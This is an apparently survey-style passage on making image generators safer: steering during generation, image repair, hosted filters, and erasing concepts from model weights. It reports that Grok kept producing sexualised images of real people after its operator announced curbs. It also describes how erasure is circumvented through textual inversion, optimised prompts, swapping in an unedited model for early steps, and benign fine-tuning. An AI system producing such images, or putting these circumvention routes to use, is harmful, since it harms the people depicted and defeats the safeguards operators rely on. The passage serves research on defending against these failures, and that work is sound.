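Suppose one entry of the estimate is 0.2 without text, 0.5 with the prompt and 0.6 with the list, and take g = 3, k = 1,000 and λ = 0.01. Ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. The prompt's estimate minus the list's is −0.1, which is below λ, and k times 0.1 is far above the cap, so μ = 1 and γ = 0.4. The steered value is 0.2 + 3 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.1.

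If the model had learned nothing about the unwanted content, the list would not change its estimate, which would stay at 0.2. γ would then be zero whatever the settings, and the result would again be 1.1. The method can steer a model away only from things the model associates with the words on the list, so the researchers advise against removing all such images from the training data.

They tested four strengths on their 4,703 prompts, with ten pictures per prompt. They also measured image quality on ordinary captions using FID (lower is better).

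| Setting | Steps before steering starts | Pictures flagged | FID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No steering | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 0 | 9% | 18.8 |

The researchers think most of the remaining 9% are false alarms by their classifiers. In the test with country names, the strong setting cut the average rate of nudity from 35% to about 9%, and the rate for Japan from over 75% to 12%.

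The delay before steering lets the model set the picture's layout first, so steering changes only details. But Mazur and colleagues found that, at least in FLUX.1, the prompt has most of its influence in the early steps, so a long delay can leave the unwanted content in place. *Detect-and-Guide* (2025) confirms that early steering can damage the picture, and uses the model's attention maps to find the parts that need changing. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) is a more recent example of steering without retraining.

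People who compared pictures from harmless prompts rated the steered version as good as or better than the original about 63% of the time. Schramowski and colleagues read this as a slight preference for steering. But the figure includes ties, so it could also reflect a slight preference for the original. It still suggests the loss of quality is small.

Steering can also be hard to notice, since the user gets a picture instead of a refusal. The researchers recognise that others could use similar techniques for censorship, and urge anyone who deploys their method to disclose what it suppresses.

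### Repairing part of a picture

A filter that withholds whole pictures makes every false alarm costly. Zhang and colleagues designed a system that tries to remove only the unsafe part:

1. It compares the prompt with the 11 most similar harmful prompts in a stored collection and the 11 most similar harmless ones, and turns the result into a safety score.
2. If the score is too low, the model draws the picture but doesn't show it to the user.
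3. The system disturbs one patch of the picture at a time and measures how much less the whole then resembles the harmful content.
4. It blurs the patches that made the largest difference and returns the rest unchanged.

Comparing a prompt with groups of examples reduces errors like the one in the skateboard example. One innocent prompt's nearest neighbour was an explicit concept because of a single word, but the group comparison correctly did not flag the prompt.

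On four sets of prompts meant to produce nudity, the system removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts that a detector counted in the unrestricted model's pictures. Stable Diffusion's checker removed 71% to 75%, and Safe Latent Diffusion removed 74% to 83% at its maximum setting but only 5% to 14% at its weakest. On harmless captions, the system scored 24.45 for agreement between picture and text, close to the unrestricted model's 24.56. Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting scored 23.03.

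Other results in the same paper are less impressive. When the researchers varied the threshold for the safety score, Stable Diffusion's checker still judged 14% to 24% of the outputs harmful. On one set of prompts, the complete system removed 99.5% of the nudity in one experiment and 92.8% in another. The paper also describes the repair as blurring, but it describes people in the sample pictures as now fully clothed, which blurring can't achieve. Repairing pictures is a sensible idea, but these discrepancies make the headline figures hard to rely on.

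### Who controls the filter

On a hosted service, the operator can change a filter for all users at once. xAI did this twice within a week in January 2026, in response to the misuse of image editing in its chatbot Grok. On 9 January, it limited image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers but left the separate Grok app open to everyone (Bloomberg, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and would stop generating such pictures in places where they are illegal (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026).

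X's new rules restricted what Grok posted in public, but the chatbot still produced sexualised images in private conversations. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine journalists uploaded photographs of themselves and asked Grok for sexualised versions. In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests, including 31 where it had been warned that the person was vulnerable, according to dev.ua's *Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people without their consent*.

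The first round began on the day of the announcement, so some of the changes may not yet have taken effect. But the journalists made their requests plainly, so unusual wording can't explain the failures. A hosted filter protects people only where the operator applies it and against what the operator chooses to forbid.

A filter on new requests also doesn't remove existing pictures. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found these deepfakes still on the platform. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and affiliated companies that operate Grok, alleging that they had misled consumers about its safeguards. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (2026), the operator replied that people had deliberately worked around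 its protections and that it keeps adjusting them.

Services that host language models can also filter prompts outside the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China at the interface to its model Kimi K3. This block was separate from any refusal by the model itself, so a copy of the weights alone wouldn't include it.

People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out its filters and steering, and a public website that offers the model may not keep its filter either. In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica, a site built around Stable Diffusion, generated pictures that the model's filter would have blocked.

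Filters that come with an open model can still help people who leave them on, especially when a harmless prompt would otherwise produce an unsafe picture. The developer has to change the weights to restrict people who would turn the filters off.

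## Erasing a concept from a trained model

Concept erasure changes a model's weights, so unlike filters and steering, it stays in place when someone downloads the model and runs it themselves. It also takes far less computation than retraining the model on filtered data. But a model that no longer draws a golf ball on request may still have most of what it needs to draw one.

### Training a model to steer away

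Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called ESD, which needs only the concept's name and no pictures. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. At each step, the second copy partly generates a picture of the concept. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that picture twice, once with the concept's name c as the prompt and once with no prompt. From these two estimates, ESD calculates what the second copy should learn to return when it gets the name:

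ε̂_new(xₜ, c) → ε̂_old(xₜ) − η · [ε̂_old(xₜ, c) − ε̂_old(xₜ)]

The difference in brackets is what the name adds to the estimate, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Ordinary guidance amplifies this difference, while ESD reverses it. If one entry of the estimate is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "golf ball", then η = 1 gives a target of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. After enough training steps, prompting with "golf ball" steers the picture away from golf balls. Safe Latent Diffusion does a similar subtraction during generation, but ESD builds it into the weights.

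The effect of erasing a concept depends on which weights the developer trains. A version called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the denoiser, and ESD-u changes all the others. When the researchers erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x mostly affected prompts that named him, while ESD-u also removed traces of his style from pictures in other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

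An ESD edit takes 1,000 training steps with one picture each, while Gandikota and colleagues report that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 hours of processor time. On the 4,703 user-written prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Gandikota and colleagues found ESD about as effective as that filtering. They also claimed that users couldn't get around it even with access to the weights, but later tests contradict this.

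### Rewriting what a word does

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, skipped training altogether. Their method, UCE, recalculates the cross-attention matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values. For each matrix, it looks for the new version W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − W_old cᵢ*‖² + Σⱼ ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the concepts to erase. Here cᵢ is the text vector of an erased concept, such as an artist's name, and cᵢ* is the vector of a replacement, such as "art" or an empty prompt. The second sum covers concepts that the developer wants to keep. The first sum is small when the erased name has the effect that its replacement used to have, and the second is small when the other names work as before. Because W enters only through squared errors of a linear function, a formula gives the best answer directly:

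W = (Σᵢ W_old cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) · (Σᵢ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The edit takes less than a minute.

The formula can change the output for concepts the developer didn't list, as an invented example shows. Suppose text vectors have two entries, and the layer multiplies each entry by a weight of 1 and adds the results. "Golf ball" is (1, 0), "tennis ball" is (1, 1) and "racket" is (0, 1), so they produce 1, 2 and 1. The developer wants "golf ball" to produce 0 and "tennis ball" to keep producing 2. The formula gives new weights of 0 and 2, which give exactly those outputs. But the new weights also change the output for "racket" from 1 to 2.

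Real text vectors have hundreds of entries, which leaves more room to separate concepts. When the researchers erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion one at a time, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%. The classifier's accuracy on the other nine kinds was 79.8%, slightly higher than before. With ESD-u, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, and its accuracy on the others fell to 63.2%.

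Erasing too many artists damages the model's other pictures. Gandikota and colleagues started with 1,000 artists, erased some and put the rest on the list to keep. Erasing 100 hardly changed the quality of pictures of everyday scenes, with an FID of 15.1 compared with 14.5 for the unedited model. Erasing 500 raised the FID to 72.4, and the pictures no longer matched their captions well.

### Making the concept itself less likely

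Gradient ascent runs pretraining backwards. On images of the unwanted concept, it adjusts the weights θ to increase the error in the noise estimate instead of reducing it:

θ ← θ + α · ∇ ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Here ∇ is the direction in which the error rises fastest and α is the step size. Pretraining uses a minus sign instead of the plus. A diffusion model's denoising error on an image reflects the probability the model assigns to that image, so raising the error on pictures of the concept makes the model less likely to generate them.

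ESD and UCE change what the model draws when given a concept's name, while gradient ascent makes the model worse at drawing the concept itself. The gradient ascent loss does nothing to protect the model's ability to draw other things that depend on the same weights.

### Avoiding a concept or losing it

A developer can't tell from ordinary prompts whether a model has lost a concept or can still generate it. Diffusion models produce a coherent picture for almost any input, including a string of random letters. If an edited model produces a meadow for the prompt "golf ball", it may have lost the ability to generate golf balls, or it may still have that ability but no longer connect it to those words.

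*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) calls these two possibilities removal and avoidance. After removal, the model should be unable to produce the concept under any conditions, whereas a model that only avoids the concept keeps some knowledge of it, which another input may bring out.

They erased ten objects, such as churches, parachutes and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then measured how often a classifier recognised the erased concept when they used ordinary prompts, a word vector learned by textual inversion, or prompts that an automated test had optimised. The last column of the table gives the accuracy on unrelated concepts.

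| Method | Ordinary prompts | Textual inversion | Optimised prompts | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

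RECE repeats edits like UCE's to remove what the previous edit missed. Task Vector first trains a model to draw the concept more, then applies the opposite change to the weights. STEREO adds training against inputs that bring the concept back.

All seven methods appear to work with ordinary prompts. Under textual inversion, however, the model edited with UCE drew the erased concept in 71.2% of pictures, close to the unedited model's 78.0%. Gradient ascent kept the rate at 0.6%, but the model drew unrelated concepts correctly only 52.2% of the time. No method in the table combined strong resistance to textual inversion with good performance on everything else.

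Most of the result probably reflects what the models already knew rather than something textual inversion taught them, because the method couldn't bring out Van Gogh's style from Ren and colleagues' photograph-only model. Most of the loss from gradient ascent was specific to the erased concepts, since the model still drew about half of the unrelated ones correctly, though some of its low score may reflect general damage to its ability to draw.

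In another test, the unedited model ran the first 5 of 50 generation steps and an edited model finished the picture. The concept appeared in 42.7% of pictures when the model had been edited with UCE and in 1.1% when it had been edited with gradient ascent. When the unedited model ran the first 10 steps, the rate for STEREO rose from 3.2% to 21.2%. The early steps determine much of a picture's content, so part of the concept came from the unedited model.

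The erasure methods also differed in what the model drew in place of the erased concept. After gradient ascent or Task Vector, it tended to draw the same substitute each time, as if the prompt still led to the right area but the model could only draw a similar concept. After ESD, it drew more varied pictures, similar to those it draws with no prompt.

Methods don't fall neatly into two groups, though. Task Vector did well against textual inversion, but the edited model could still fill in the missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend several kinds of test. They didn't study acts, relationships or abstract ideas such as violence, which may behave differently from objects and styles. Two of the researchers, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, had helped develop ESD and UCE.

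### Why complete removal damages other concepts

An image model draws each concept with features it also uses for other concepts. The features that produce a golf ball, for example, also help produce other round things, white things and things on grass. Mazur and colleagues found that drawing a baseball bat depends on features for related words such as "glove". If an edit leaves these shared features alone, the model keeps most of what it needs to draw the erased concept, but weakening them makes other pictures worse.

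SalUn uses unsafe pictures to find the weights that matter most for nudity, then retrains the model to connect the concept with safe pictures. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that this method reduced exposed feet, armpits and bellies more than the body parts it was meant to remove. The researchers think the model had come to associate the whole human body with nudity.

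In *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) try to explain theoretically why erasing a concept distorts other pictures. They define a concept's entanglement as the information it shares with pictures from prompts that don't mention it. Dogs appear in pictures of parks, pets and families, so "dog" is more entangled than an obscure painter's style. Fu and colleagues argue that the more entangled a concept is, the more its removal must distort other pictures, because a model of limited size uses the same weights for both. They only sketch the proof, but the conclusion fits Lu and colleagues' measurements.

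They also offer a guarantee for complete erasure. Let C be 1 if a prompt contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let X be the resulting picture. Erasure is complete when

P(X | C = 1) = P(X | C = 0)

so that the picture reveals nothing about whether the prompt contained the concept. To get there, they train the model against a discriminator, a classifier that looks at a picture and guesses the value of C.

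The discriminator's error rate limits how much information can remain. If half of the prompts contain the concept and the best possible discriminator is wrong in a share e of cases, then by a standard result at most 1 − 2e bits remain. That is 0.02 bits at e = 0.49 and zero at e = 0.5. Fu and colleagues give the formula log(1 / (1 − 2e)), which can't be right because it grows without limit as e approaches 0.5, where they conclude that no information remains.

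Even with the corrected formula, the guarantee rests on strong assumptions:

- The discriminator is the best possible one. A real discriminator may miss traces that a better one would find.
- Training reaches the point where the two distributions match. The researchers acknowledge that this rarely happens exactly, and propose a weaker, approximate version.
- New prompts behave like the ones in training. The proof that no rewording can recover the concept takes this for granted, but someone who looks for a way around the erasure will look for prompts that behave differently.
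- For prompts that combine several concepts, the erased concept is independent of the others.

The definition also allows odd results. A model that put a golf ball in every picture would meet it perfectly, because the picture would no longer show whether the prompt had asked for one.

### What current methods achieve

Chen and colleagues tested 13 ways to suppress nudity, violence and horror in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 5,637 prompts. They scored each method by the proportion of the original model's unsafe pictures it eliminated. Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting, which steers generation without changing the model's weights, scored highest at 91.8%. The best method that changes weights was AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder against adversarial prompts and scored 70.6%. UCE scored 26.1% and ESD-u 5.4%.

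ESD-u had done much better in the UCE study, where it cut detected nudity by 64%. Chen and colleagues asked each text-based method to erase 14 words at once, including "nudity" and "disturbing", and they suspect that methods such as ESD need different settings for each concept. A score from one study is therefore a poor guide to how a method will do on another list of concepts. Methods that change weights did worse on horror than on nudity or violence, probably because horror depends more on mood and symbols than on particular objects.

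Strong erasure again came with worse image quality. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes MACE as a method that can erase up to 100 concepts at once. In Chen and colleagues' test with adversarial prompts, MACE eliminated 85% of unsafe pictures, but its FID on ordinary captions (lower is better) was 51.2, compared with 17.8 for ESD-u.

Two methods from 2026 reduce this trade-off. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a developer usually erases one word, while users can prompt with many related ones. After ESD erased "nudity", the model's response to "naked" also changed a lot, but its response to "sexual" and "erotic" changed little. AEGIS therefore looks for a target near the centre of the group of related words. It also limits how far the weights can move from their original values.

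Three sets of adversarial tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 brought back nudity in 3.5% to 12.1% of cases with AEGIS, 69.7% to 87.9% with ESD, and 33.1% to 93.6% with UCE. SalUn came fairly close to AEGIS, at 7.0% to 19.9%, but it doubled the FID from 16.7 to 33.6, compared with 17.4 for AEGIS.

In *OPSD-Erase*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also tested Z-Image, a newer model that uses flow matching. They argue that earlier methods often train on partly finished pictures that differ from those the edited model will produce in use, so small errors remain and can add up over the steps of generation. OPSD-Erase instead has the model generate pictures as it would for a user. At each step, it trains the model to respond to the forbidden prompt as the original model would respond to a safe replacement. It also trains the model to respond to unrelated prompts as it did before.

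The researchers compared it with an adaptation of ESD. The GenEval scores show how well the models still follow ordinary prompts.

| Test on Z-Image | Unedited | ESD-style | OPSD-Erase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *After erasing sexual content* | | | |
| Unsafe rate, user-written prompts | 10.6% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Unsafe rate, four adversarial sets | 17.6–46.4% | 0.5–19.0% | 0–2.8% |
| GenEval | 61.2 | 54.1 | 59.1 |
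| *After erasing seven kinds of unsafe content* | | | |
| Unsafe rate, user-written prompts | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| GenEval | 61.2 | 14.5 | 55.2 |

The ESD-style method had the lowest unsafe rate for the seven categories, but only because the model had largely stopped following prompts. OPSD-Erase had a higher unsafe rate but kept the model usable. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, OPSD-Erase cut the rate of sexual content on user-written prompts from 34.7% to 0.5% and left the FID almost unchanged.

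These results support the main argument for erasure, that it prevents accidental and casual output. An edited model is much less likely to give an unsafe picture to someone who types an ordinary request, or to someone who asks for one directly but gives up when that doesn't work. If Kamachee and colleagues are right that small obstacles deter many people, erasure could prevent a good deal of harm.

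The results provide less evidence about residual knowledge, because they come from tests with text prompts. In Lu and colleagues' study, optimised prompts brought back the concept in only 7.2% of pictures from the RECE models, while textual inversion did so in 58.2%. An erasure method can become much more robust to prompts without removing the model's knowledge of the concept.

### Harmless fine-tuning can bring a concept back

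People can also undo erasure without trying to. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and a more aggressive method called SDD. They then fine-tuned the models on three collections of cartoon pictures without nudity. The table shows the share of generated pictures with exposed body parts when prompts asked for nudity or hinted at it.

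| Model | Before fine-tuning | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, all weights fine-tuned | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| SDD, all weights fine-tuned | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |

Fine-tuning on safe pictures raised the unsafe rate of every model that Friedrich and colleagues tested, so the unedited model is an important control here. Its rate fell slightly while the edited models' rates rose, so a general effect of fine-tuning can't explain the increase. The edited models were regaining part of an ability they once had.

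The rise was largest with Danbooru, which the researchers chose because its drawings are near the border between safe and unsafe. But it also happened with Pokémon, which has little to do with human bodies. Fine-tuning an ESD model on the same collections also partly restored Van Gogh's style, which the model had lost.

Nudity returned early in fine-tuning, before the models had picked up the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues think that the weights first drift back towards their original values. To check, they reversed the LoRA addition from fine-tuning and applied it to the original model, which then drew less nudity. The addition had apparently learned to cancel the erasure, although none of its training pictures showed nudity.

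They propose keeping the two changes apart. If W₀ stands for the original weights, the final model uses

W = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW_ft

where ΔW_safe is the erasure and ΔW_ft is the new style. Normally a user trains ΔW_ft with the erasure in place, so it can learn to counteract it. Kim and colleagues remove ΔW_safe during fine-tuning and put it back afterwards. With this method, the average rate across the three collections was 6.1% for ESD and 1.8% for SDD, instead of 17.1% and 29.1% with ordinary LoRA.

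This helps a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, or a user who wants to keep the protection. It doesn't restrict anyone else, because a person who has the parts separately can leave out ΔW_safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes another approach, IMMA, which changes the weights in advance to make unwanted fine-tuning harder.

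Zheng and colleagues designed OPSD-Erase specifically for open-weight models, but they assume that the attacker only writes prompts. They leave out fine-tuning because someone who can retrain a model can, in principle, put back any concept that its developer erased or filtered out.
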